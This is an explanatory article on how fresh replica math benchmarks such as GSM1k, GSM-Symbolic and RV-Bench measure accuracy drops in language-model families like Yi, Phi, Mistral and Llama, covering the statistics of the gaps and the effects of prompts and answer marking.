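# Which language-model families lose most accuracy on fresh replica math sets, and why

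## What does a drop on a fresh replica set measure?

Researchers measure the mathematical ability of language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an answer key. The standard benchmark for elementary mathematics has been GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Freelance contractors wrote the problems, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). In a typical problem, the solver must find how many pages a man writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them.

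GSM8K's test problems and solutions have been public since 2021, and developers train language models largely on text from the internet. A high GSM8K score can therefore reflect skill at word problems or, in part, familiarity with GSM8K. A model can gain that familiarity in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, or in fine-tuning, when the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set, such as worked solutions to maths problems. A base model has only been pretrained, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. Outsiders can rarely check the training data used at either stage. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open (open-weight) model, but usually not its training data, and a closed model runs only on its developer's own service.

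One way around the secrecy is to rebuild the test. Recht et al. did this for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They made new test sets for two standard image-labelling benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared the accuracy of existing classifiers on the old and new sets. Zhang et al. applied the same idea to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Working at Scale AI, a company that produces training data for AI developers, they commissioned 1,205 new problems in GSM8K's style and called the set GSM1k. It substitutes for an unpublished GSM8K test set, which no longer exists.

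### The replica gap

The quantity of interest is a subtraction:

replica gap = accuracy on the original benchmark − accuracy on the replica

The replica gap is a model's accuracy on the original benchmark minus its accuracy on the fresh replica, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the model does worse on the fresh problems. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a recent example. SDAR-Chat, a family of general-purpose chat models, sometimes beat the researchers' own specialised reasoning models on GSM8K, and the researchers suspected that the chat models were already familiar with the benchmark. SDAR-4B-Chat solved 86.13% of GSM8K and 82.57% of its replica, GSM1k, so its replica gap is 3.56 points.

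They also ran the same SDAR model, which writes text in blocks, with the block length doubled from 32 to 64 tokens (word fragments). The GSM8K score stayed almost unchanged at 85.90%, but the GSM1k score fell to 79.25%. This widened the gap to 6.65 points, although the model and its training data were the same. A replica gap thus depends on both the model and how it is run, so gaps from different laboratories are hard to compare unless the settings agree.

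The two scores in a gap must also come from the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues gave every model a few-shot prompt, which shows solved examples before the question. The prompt held five examples from GSM8K's training problems, whichever set the question came from, and a program took the last number in the response as the answer. Because GSM8K examples might favour GSM8K questions, they repeated the test with examples from elsewhere and found the same general pattern. For its public leaderboard, Scale AI instead had people pick out each model's final answer by hand. The leaderboard page, *Math*, reports higher accuracies as a result, with a large jump for the verbose Claude 3 Opus. Subtracting one of these GSM1k scores from a machine-marked GSM8K score would give a gap that is too small.

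### Three sources of fresh problems

GSM1k's problems are new and hand-written, which is the most expensive approach but detects the widest range of memorisation. A model that has memorised GSM8K's questions, or the steps that solve each of them, gets no help from that memory on a different problem. However, if the new problems are harder than the originals, every model's score falls, and the fall looks just like lost familiarity. Hand-written replicas also miss familiarity with the benchmark's style. If a developer trains a model heavily on problems in GSM8K's style, the model may gain about as much on GSM1k, which imitates that style, as on GSM8K, and the gap will stay near zero.

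Resampled variants are much easier to produce. A program takes an existing problem and changes the names and numbers but keeps the method of solution. In the best-known set, GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. A drop on such variants can reveal that a model depends on the exact wording or figures of the original. But a model that has memorised how to solve the original can solve the variant by the same steps, so the absence of a drop does little to rule out memorisation. Zhang and colleagues add that this method covers only a tiny part of the possible problems.

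Even the drops on GSM-Symbolic are less certain than they first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported consistent declines across 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models using a statistical model that lets each of the 100 source questions have its own difficulty, because 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger whole numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those 8 cases. So a resampled set can also fail to match its source, even when the template is meant to vary the numbers without affecting difficulty.

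The third source is an exam held after the model was trained. Nobody has to write new questions, and the questions cannot be in data collected before the exam. However, it is hard to know when a developer stopped collecting data, so only an exam held after the model's release is sure to be newer than the training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a case from physics. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it released the model on 19 February 2026, about seven months after the International Physics Olympiad set its theory paper on 21 July 2025. The olympiad problems could have entered the training data during those months, because developers commonly build several releases on one pretrained model and add newer data in the later stages of training.

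A later exam also has no matched original. A model may score lower on this year's exam than on last year's because it had seen last year's, or because this year's is harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how much the date of a text can matter. Braun trained a simple classifier to tell Wikipedia passages about events before a training cutoff from passages about later events. It used only features such as the passages' words, their length and how predictable they were to a separate reference model, and nothing computed by the language model under examination. It was right about 86% of the time, because the passages differed in topic and vocabulary. On two samples from a single collection of text, without these differences, it did no better than chance.

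### How Scale AI built and matched GSM1k

GSM1k is a hand-written replica of GSM8K, so the meaning of an accuracy gap between them depends on how closely their problems match. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and had to write a new one that needed the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues estimated the number of steps by counting the calculator marks in GSM8K's written solutions, which they call a rough measure. They requested problems at each difficulty level in the same proportions as in GSM8K. The writers used no language models. In one GSM1k problem, a man buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 on the trade, and the solver must find his selling price per share.

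The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A general quality audit cut these to 1,375. The remaining problems still tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and language models are known to make more errors with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 to match the sizes of the answers as closely as possible.

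In the first of three checks, 19 people who had written none of the problems tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of sets of five, with the other four from GSM8K, and earned a reward when they succeeded. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with an expected 20% from guessing. The standard deviation for guessing over that many attempts is about 1.2 points, so the excess of 1.83 points is weak evidence of a visible difference between the two sets.

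The second check compared difficulty. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, but with so few people tested, it could also be slightly harder. The standard deviations were 0.93 and 1.11 problems, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.4 problems, more than the difference of 0.29. A slightly easier GSM1k would fit the small negative gaps of a few models, including Claude, and would mean that positive gaps somewhat understate the effect of familiarity.

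For the third check, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which cannot have seen GSM8K because they were trained only on data from before 2021. Each model scored about the same on both sets. This is the most direct control of the three, but both models are weak at such problems, and when a model fails most of the questions on both sets, its two scores have little room to differ.

The two sets could still differ in some way that nobody measured. Braun notes that, besides memory of the test questions, a positive gap could reflect imperfect matching, hidden extra difficulty in GSM1k, or a model's adaptation to surface conventions of GSM8K that the new writers did not reproduce. He proposes a machine version of the odd-one-out test, checking whether the same kind of classifier can tell the two sets apart, but has not yet run it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that the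 gaps support a concern about exposure but do not separate contamination from other explanations. That seems right for any one model's gap. However, a mismatch between the sets would tend to hurt models of similar strength to a similar degree, so it does not explain large differences among them well.

### Has GSM1k stayed unseen?

A replica works only while models have not trained on it. Zhang and colleagues at first published only 50 examples from GSM1k. They promised to release the full set in June 2025, or sooner if three open models of separate lineage reached 95% accuracy. To test closed models, they had to send the questions to the developers' servers. They thought developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked that way.

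Scale AI appears to have released the full GSM1k. Jeff Da, one of the paper's authors, uploaded a test file of questions with whole-number answers to the company's *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site. The site lists the dataset as having between 1,000 and 10,000 rows, which is consistent with the full 1,205. The exact release date is uncertain, and the licence field is blank, although the team had promised the permissive MIT licence. That may be why Braun, writing in August 2026, still treats GSM1k as a set that nobody may redistribute. Scale AI's leaderboard page still mentions only the 50 public examples, but the company retired that page in January 2025.

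The release of GSM1k doesn't affect the results for models from 2023 and 2024, because their training was already over. For later models, a small gap may now mean either that familiarity with the original set didn't raise the model's accuracy or that the model has seen both sets. A large positive gap is still informative, because exposure to GSM1k would tend to shrink it.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

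Even with perfect matching, two different sets of questions will give slightly different scores by luck. If a model's true accuracy on both sets is p, and the sets hold n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For a model at 75% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.1875, and with 1,319 and 1,205 questions, 1/1,319 + 1/1,205 is about 0.00159. The standard error is the square root of their product, 0.017, or 1.7 points. A 95% interval for a single model's gap extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, to each side, so a measured gap of 3 points at this accuracy is compatible with no true gap.

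The uncertainty in the drop depends on the model's accuracy and is about 3.9 points either way at 50% and 1.7 at 95%. A percentage point also means something different at low and high accuracy, which is a reason to compare models of similar accuracy or to use log-odds. For SDAR-4B-Chat at its shorter block length, the margin is about 2.8 points, so the gap of 3.56 points probably reflects a real difference in performance, but the true gap could be anywhere from under 1 point to more than 6.

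Zhang and colleagues therefore put little weight on single models and look for patterns across whole families. This helps less than the number of models suggests, because every model answers the same questions. If GSM1k contains a few more hard problems than GSM8K, every model's gap grows, and averaging over ten members of a family does not remove the error. Comparing families removes much of it, because the harder problems affect both families. If nearly all of a family's members lose more than equally accurate rivals on the same 2,524 questions, that is much better evidence of familiarity than any single gap of 3 or 4 points.

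## Which families lost most on GSM1k?

In the final GSM1k results, Yi has the largest average replica gap, at 5.8 points, followed by Xwin-Math at 5.3. Yi is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company 01.AI. Xwin-Math consists of Llama 2 models that outside developers fine-tuned on mathematics. Phi, Microsoft's line of small models, averages 3.8 points across six models, and Meta's Llama 3 averages 3.5. The ten models released by the French company Mistral AI itself average 2.3. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all closed families, average close to zero or below.

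These are unweighted means of the gaps under the standard few-shot prompt, from the version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues posted on 22 November 2024. They are too imprecise to rank the families exactly. At 50% accuracy, chance can move one model's gap by almost 4 points in either direction, so the 2-point difference between Yi and Phi could easily be due to chance.

Yi-6B-Chat, a chat model with 6 billion parameters, has the largest gap of any single model, at 8.0 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL is second, at 7.2. Researchers outside Mistral AI made it by training Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model further on mathematics, using a second model to score each step of a solution. Counting it as a Mistral model would raise that family's mean gap from 2.3 to about 2.7 points.

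Yet the finding became associated with Phi and Mistral. In the abstract of the first version, from May 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave them as the examples of families with "systematic overfitting across almost all model sizes". The abstract of the NeurIPS version mentions only "several families", but the summary on Scale AI's website still names Phi and Mistral.

Even in the first results, Xwin-Math and Yi lost more accuracy on average (10.1 and 7.2 points) than Phi and Mistral (7.0 and 4.7). Phi and Mistral had more well-known models, most of which lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern "to a lesser extent", which fits the number of models in Yi and Xwin better than the size of their losses.

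### How much do models within a family differ?

The first version's results for 69 models show how much individual models can differ from their family's mean. All gaps are in percentage points. The "above chance" columns count the models whose gap is positive and statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. The standard prompt includes five solved GSM8K problems, and the alternative prompt includes eight solved problems from outside GSM8K.

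| Family (May 2024 results) | Models | Range, standard | Mean, standard | Above chance, standard | Range, alternative | Mean, alternative | Above chance, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math | 2 | 10.1 to 10.1 | 10.1 | 2 | 5.8 to 7.6 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Yi | 2 | 7.1 to 7.3 | 7.2 | 2 | 6.1 to 6.2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Phi | 4 | 4.8 to 9.8 | 7.0 | 4 | 3.9 to 6.5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Mistral (own models) | 10 | 0.0 to 9.9 | 4.7 | 6 | −0.7 to 4.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
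| Llama 3 | 4 | 2.0 to 6.2 | 4.0 | 2 | −3.5 to 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gemma | 6 | −0.8 to 7.7 | 3.2 | 3 | −0.7 to 6.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| CodeLlama | 12 | 0.0 to 6.3 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.3 to 5.9 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | −0.4 to 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gemini | 2 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 to 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| GPT (3.5 and 4) | 3 | −0.7 to 0.7 | 0.0 | 0 | −1.6 to 1.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.4 to 0.0 | −1.4 | 0 | −2.6 to 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

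A family's mean gap depends heavily on which model sizes the developer released. Gemma, Google's open-weight family, averages 3.2 points, but its three 2-billion-parameter models solve 10% to 18% of GSM8K and so have little accuracy to lose. Its three 7-billion-parameter models average 6.3 points, close to Phi. Size also affects the mean for CodeLlama, Meta's family for programming. Its three smallest models solve less than 20% of GSM8K and have gaps below 1 point, while its three largest average 4.9.

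Mistral's losses vary more widely than any other family's, so a single figure for the family describes few of its models well. The three 7-billion-parameter models lost 1.9 to 2.9 points, the two versions of the larger Mixtral-8x7B lost 4.6 and 4.8, and the two versions of the still larger Mixtral-8x22B lost 9.2 and 9.9. Mistral Large, the company's strongest model at the time, scored 85.3% on both sets.

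Developers who fine-tuned other companies' models for mathematics also produced some of the largest gaps. Xwin-Math-7B solved 52.9% of GSM8K, compared with 14.1% for Llama-2-7b, but it solved only 42.8% of GSM1k. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new problems, although the gap rose from 2.3 to 10.1 points. Math-Shepherd had a gap of 13.4 points in these first results, while Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model of the same size, had a gap of 2.9. Something in the later training probably widened these gaps, so knowing who developed the original model does little to explain them.

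Several models outside these families also had some of the largest losses. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter base model lost 9.3 points, Falcon-180B-chat lost 6.5, and Cohere's Command lost 6.2. Of the 69 models, 34 lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at the 5% level, and none gained a significant amount.

### Why did the largest drops shrink between versions?

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points. That figure came from Math-Shepherd, which solved 74.5% of GSM8K and 61.1% of GSM1k. They also reported a drop of almost 10 points for Phi-3, based on Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, which scored 78.2% and 68.4%. In the final version the maximum is 8 points. The family means fell too:

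| Family | Mean gap, May 2024 | Mean gap, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Xwin-Math | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| Phi | 7.0 (four models) | 3.8 (six models) |
| Llama 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral (own models) | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The team made two known changes in procedure. It raised the maximum length of a model's answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens, and it revised the problem set, which went from 1,250 problems in the first version to 1,205 in the last. Both sets came from the same pool of 1,375 audited problems, so they must share at least 1,080. The team also reworded some of the problems it kept, including a published example in which Janet must finish listening to 20 albums by Saturday.

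A short output limit can create a gap by causing marking errors. If the limit cuts a solution off halfway, the marking program treats an intermediate result as the answer and marks the solution wrong, even if the model was on course. This lowers both scores equally if it happens equally often on both sets. It widens the gap only if a model writes longer solutions to GSM1k problems than to GSM8K problems. A model might do that if it had learned GSM8K's terse solutions and reproduced them more readily on the problems it knew. Familiarity would then still explain some of the extra gap, but the gap would overstate how many new problems the model could not solve.

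For some models, only the GSM1k score changed. In an appendix added after May 2024, Zhang and colleagues give machine-marked scores for a group of models that overlaps with the first table. Llama 3 70B Instruct has the same GSM8K score in both places, 89.6%, but its GSM1k score rises from 87.6% to 89.5%, nearly closing the gap. CodeLlama 34B Instruct also keeps its GSM8K score, 41.5%, while its GSM1k score rises from 35.7% to 36.6%. If a longer answer limit had rescued many of these models' cut-off solutions, some GSM8K scores should have risen too, so the revised problems are the likelier explanation for these two models. The same appendix shows no change on either set for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral Large, so the two cases are weak evidence about the other families.

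The revision made a large difference for mistral-small. In the first version, the model solved 79.0% of GSM8K and 71.8% of GSM1k, a gap of 7.2 points and more than four standard errors from zero. In the final version, the gap is no longer significant in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, so it must be below 4 points whatever the model's accuracy. The revised problems and answer limit may not fully explain the change. The team tested the model under the name *mistral-small-latest*, a label that a company can move to a newer model, so a later rerun may have tested a different model. One of the paper's plots also shows mistral-small at 66.8% and 60.5%, about 12 points lower on both sets than in the first table, with a similar gap of 6.3 points.

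Phi-2, by contrast, is an open-weight model that stays the same from one run to the next. It started with a gap of almost the same size, 7.4 points, scoring 56.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on GSM1k. Its family's mean gap fell by about 3 points between the versions, partly because the family grew from four models to six. The two added models cannot explain the whole fall, because even if they had no gap, the original four would average only 5.7 points in the final results, down from 7.0.

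Against the trend, Yi-6B-Chat's gap grew from 7.3 points in May to 8.0 in November, so neither the longer limit nor the revised problems reduced it. The model reached the top of the list mainly because the gaps that had been larger in May shrank.

### What happens with a different prompt?

The alternative prompt differs from the standard one in several ways. It uses the same eight examples for every question, while the standard prompt uses five that vary. None of the eight comes from GSM8K, and they are very easy, such as finding how many lollipops Jason gave away if he started with 20 and now has 12. Each solution gives its final number after the words "The answer is", while GSM8K's solutions give it after a row of hash signs.

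Zhang and colleagues found that this prompt reduced the gap by about 1 point on average across all models. Mistral's mean gap fell more, from 4.7 to 1.8 points in the first version and from 2.3 to about 0.9 in the final version. Llama 3's gap fell from 4.0 to 0.6 in the first version. Yi's fell only from 7.2 to 6.2, and all four Phi models kept gaps above chance. Math-Shepherd's gap grew slightly, from 13.4 to 13.8.

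Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K examples in the prompt may activate whatever a model has memorised of the benchmark. On the simplest reading of that idea, taking the examples away should lower the GSM8K score. In the first version's results, some models did lose accuracy on GSM8K, but several whose gaps shrank considerably gained instead, including these three:

| Model | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, alternative | GSM1k, standard | GSM1k, alternative |
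|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 77.0 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 78.2 | 80.1 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.9 | 54.7 | 44.2 | 52.9 |

All three models did better on both sets, and their gaps narrowed because they improved more on the new problems. Mixtral-8x22B gained 4 points on GSM8K and more than 11 on GSM1k. So the standard prompt seems to have lowered these models' scores more on the new problems. Their answers may have been cut off or misread, or the prompt may have led them to answer in a style that suited GSM8K better. That style could reflect memorisation, as a habit that helps with old problems and hurts with new ones, but these scores give no particular reason to prefer this explanation to a problem with answer length or format.

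Zhang and colleagues wrote two more prompts in the alternative format, each with eight examples from GSM8K, to separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. They tested the families with the largest gaps on these prompts. Results varied considerably with the choice of examples alone, but the general pattern of drops remained. They also ran the standard prompt with every number of examples from one to ten and found a gap for almost every model at almost every number. The evidence that these families have gaps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large the gaps are or how the families rank.

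### Models whose answers the program misread

The clearest marking failure involves deepseek-math-7b-rl, a model that DeepSeek trained for mathematics. Under the standard prompt in the first version, it appeared to solve only 18.5% of GSM8K and 20.7% of GSM1k, which made it look better on fresh problems. Under the alternative prompt, it scored 75.4% and 64.6%, a gap of 10.8 points, the second largest of all 69 models. The model could solve the problems, but the marking program misread most of its answers to the standard prompt. In the final version, switching from the standard to the alternative prompt also widens its gap, from −3.1 points to +6.4.

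OpenMath-Llama-2-70b, a mathematical fine-tune of Llama 2, probably had the same problem under both prompts. It scored about 17% on GSM8K, while the general-purpose Llama-2-70b scored 54%. Such a low score reflects the format of the answers more than skill, so the accompanying gap of roughly 3 to 4 points means little.

Misreading also affected the Claude models, which have the most negative mean gap of any family. For 11 models, mostly strong ones, Zhang and colleagues had people pick out the final answers on both sets. Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K and from 82.5% to 95.2% on GSM1k, which moved its gap from −2.3 points to +0.3. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap moved from −2.4 points to between −1 and 0. The apparent advantage on new problems was therefore largely due to how the answers were marked.

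Human marking revealed only small losses in the other strong models. GPT-4 Turbo had a gap of 0.1 points, GPT-4o 1.4, Llama 3 70B Instruct 1.6 and Mistral Large 1.7. CodeLlama 34B Instruct, the only weak model in the group, had a gap of 4.7 points with human marking and 4.9 with the program. In this group, the marking method changed accuracies a great deal but gaps by at most about 3 points. A change of 3 points is small compared with Math-Shepherd's gap but larger than the mean Mistral gap.

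### Which gaps are larger than chance would produce?

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the accuracy gap by its standard error to give z. In the paper's first version, mistral-medium scored 79.0% on GSM8k and 75.2% on GSM1k, a gap of 3.8 points. The standard error was 1.66 points, so z was about 2.29.

A two-tailed p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if the model is equally good at both sets. For a z of 2.29, it is 2.2%. A one-tailed p-value counts only differences in the expected direction, so it is half as large, 1.1%. A gap is significant at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.96 in a two-tailed test or 1.645 in a one-tailed test. At 80% accuracy, these thresholds correspond to gaps of about 3.1 and 2.6 points.

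The p-values in the first version are two-tailed, as labeled. Those in the final version have the same label but match one-tailed values, so the p-value for each drop is half as large as the label implies. The two-tailed test is the safer choice because differences in both directions were plausible. The people who solved both sets by hand did slightly better on GSM1k, and so did several models. A one-tailed test would be reasonable for researchers who had decided beforehand to look only for drops.

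The choice of paper version and prompt matters most for Mistral. In a two-tailed test of the final results, mistral-medium is the only one of Mistral's own ten models with a gap significant at the 5% level. In the first version, six models had significant gaps, including both Mixtral-8x22B models, whose gaps exceeded 9 points. With that version's alternative prompt, only Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct did. One would expect this variation if the true gaps were small and the procedure affected the measured gaps about as much as the model did.

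The losses were more consistent for Phi, Yi and Xwin-Math, whose eight models in the first version all had gaps above chance under both prompts. Llama 3 was less consistent. Its two 8-billion-parameter models had above-chance gaps of 5.7 and 6.2 points under the standard prompt, but neither had one under the alternative prompt. Under that prompt, Llama-3-70B scored 3.5 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a difference that was also above chance.

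Testing 69 models will also produce some false positives. If no model had a true gap, a two-tailed test at the 5% level would flag about 3 or 4 on average, and only about half of those would be drops. The first version had far more significant drops, with 34 under the standard prompt and 24 under the alternative. This is strong evidence that some models do worse on GSM1k, but not that any particular model near the threshold does.

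### Does a consistent drop across a family add evidence?

A pattern across a model family can be unlikely to arise by chance even when a single model's gap is too small to be statistically significant. In the first version, nine of Mistral's ten models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k under the standard prompt. If each had an independent, even chance of scoring lower, nine or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues focused on families for this reason, and their reasoning is sound up to a point, since many small drops in the same direction are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone.

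But the ten results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions and related models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct is a further-trained version of Mixtral-8x22B, so if GSM1k happens to contain a few more problems that the base model cannot solve, both will probably show a drop. Those two drops would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

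The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If each gap has a standard error σ, and the chance errors of any two models have a correlation ρ, the standard error of the mean of k gaps is

σ √( (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k )

For ten models with a σ of 1.7 points, the value at about 75% accuracy, the standard error of the mean is 0.54 points with no correlation. Mistral's final mean of 2.3 is then more than four standard errors above zero. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the standard error rises to 1.26 points and the mean is only 1.8 standard errors above zero. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation the standard error cannot fall below 1.2 points. The actual correlation could be estimated from each model's answers to each question, using a statistical model like the one Długosz and colleagues applied to GSM-Symbolic.

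GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop on the same questions, so GSM1k cannot be much harder for every model. This makes the gaps of Yi, Xwin-Math and Phi more credible. It is weaker support for Mistral's gap, which is only 1 or 2 points larger than those of the closed models, a difference that a change of prompt or marking can produce. The closed models are also more capable than most of the models with large gaps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from general ability.

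A family's models can also all shift in the same direction for reasons other than familiarity with the old problems. Models from one developer tend to write answers in similar ways, so a flaw in the marking can raise or lower the whole family's scores. In the first version, the Claude models' results were as consistent as Mistral's, but none of the four did worse on GSM1k. Human marking removed most of the difference for the two models where it was largest.

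## Do other fresh versions of GSM8K and MATH rank the families the same way?

The rankings on other fresh versions only partly match the ranking on GSM1k. On most of these sets, OpenAI's models again lose less accuracy than small open-weight models, but the order of the open-weight families varies by set. Phi and Mistral lose about equally on altered GSM8K problems. On altered problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, small models from Alibaba's Qwen family have the most striking losses, and Phi does no worse than its rivals.

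MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Most models that do well on GSM8K still get some of these problems wrong.

Most of these other sets consist of altered problems, and some alterations change the method of solution. One GSM8K-style problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. Changing the prices leaves the steps the same, but adding a third price after 25 minutes makes the problem longer, and a model may fail simply because the problem is harder.

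### How much do models lose when the numbers in GSM8K change?

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models up to GPT-4o and o1-preview on variants of 100 GSM8K questions, arranged in 50 sets of 100. The templates for these variants included conditions that keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. Each model saw eight worked GSM8K examples before every question.

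The gaps below compare accuracy on the 100 original questions with mean accuracy on the variants.

| Family | Gap by model | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 11.5; Mistral-7B-v0.1 6.9; Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 6.0; Mathstral-7B 6.0; Mistral-7B-v0.3 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Phi | Phi-2 11.6; Phi-3-medium 6.5; Phi-3.5-mini 5.9; Phi-3-small 5.3; Phi-3-mini 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-9B-it 7.9; Gemma-7B-it 7.4; Gemma-2-2B-it 5.9; Gemma-2-27B-it 3.7; Gemma-2B-it 2.8 | 5.5 |
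| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini 3.3; o1-preview 3.3; GPT-4o 0.1; o1-mini −1.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct −0.6 | −0.6 |

The table leaves out five base models from the Gemma and Llama families. In the published results, each has exactly the same score on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, probably because of a copying error. If those scores were right, the base Llama-3-8B would have gained 13.6 points on the variants and the base Gemma-7B would have lost 24.4.

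Most individual models' gaps are small compared with ordinary variation. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 50 sets was typically 2 to 4 points, and the original 100 questions amount to one more such set. Phi-3-mini's gap is about one and a half standard deviations. The gaps of Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 are more than three standard deviations, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Phi-2 solved 53% of the original questions and 41.4% of the variants. Its accuracy returned to 53% when Mirzadeh and colleagues made each problem easier by removing a clause.

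Changing only the names of people, places and foods left accuracy much closer to the original score. Most of the loss came from the new numbers. Długosz and colleagues found that these were larger than the originals.

A newer experiment on the same 100 questions also suggests that wording matters little. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model paraphrase each problem at up to five strengths while keeping every number and the answer. Accuracy, weighted towards the most heavily altered problems, was only slightly below each model's score on the originals:

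| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Misspelt or corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 |

Phi-4-mini lost the most in both tests, but paraphrasing lowered its score by only about 1 to 2 points more than the others'. Its large loss on misspelt text reflects trouble reading noisy input rather than familiarity with GSM8K. The paraphrase test can also miss memorisation, because a model that had memorised an answer could still give it.

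### Which families lose most on altered MATH problems?

*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison on MATH, covering 33 models, most from 2024 and early 2025. For each of 115 MATH test problems, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that picks new values and computes the new answer. They used these programs to generate five variants of each problem, called RV-Bench, and manually kept the size of the numbers and the conceptual difficulty close to the original. Every model did worse on the variants, and the gaps for the main families were as follows.

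| Family | Gap by model | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | Yi-1.5-34B-Chat 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Mistral | Mathstral-7B 13.9; Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 | Llama-3.1-8B 14.6; Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 13.7; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11.0; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 10.3; Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 15.1; Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 15.0; Qwen2.5-7B 13.7; Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 10.4; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 10.1; QwQ-32B-Preview 7.5; Qwen2.5-Max 7.3; Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 6.8 | 10.7 |
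| Gemma | Gemma-2-9B-it 13.9; Gemma-2-27B-it 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Phi | Phi-3-mini 13.2; Phi-3-medium 11.3; Phi-4 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Pro 8.0 | 8.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 11.7; GPT-4o 6.8; o1-mini 6.4; o1-preview 5.0; o3-mini 4.9 | 7.0 |

These means reflect the strength of the models tested more than who made them. Hong and colleagues found that models with lower accuracy on the variants tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.72. Older and smaller models therefore raise a family's mean loss, as GPT-3.5 Turbo does for OpenAI.

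Among models that solved between 57% and 67% of the original problems, the gaps run from 7.0 to 13.9 points. The two Phi-3 models lie inside this range, alongside Yi, Gemma, Mathstral, Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Phi's gaps in these results are not unusual for models of similar accuracy.

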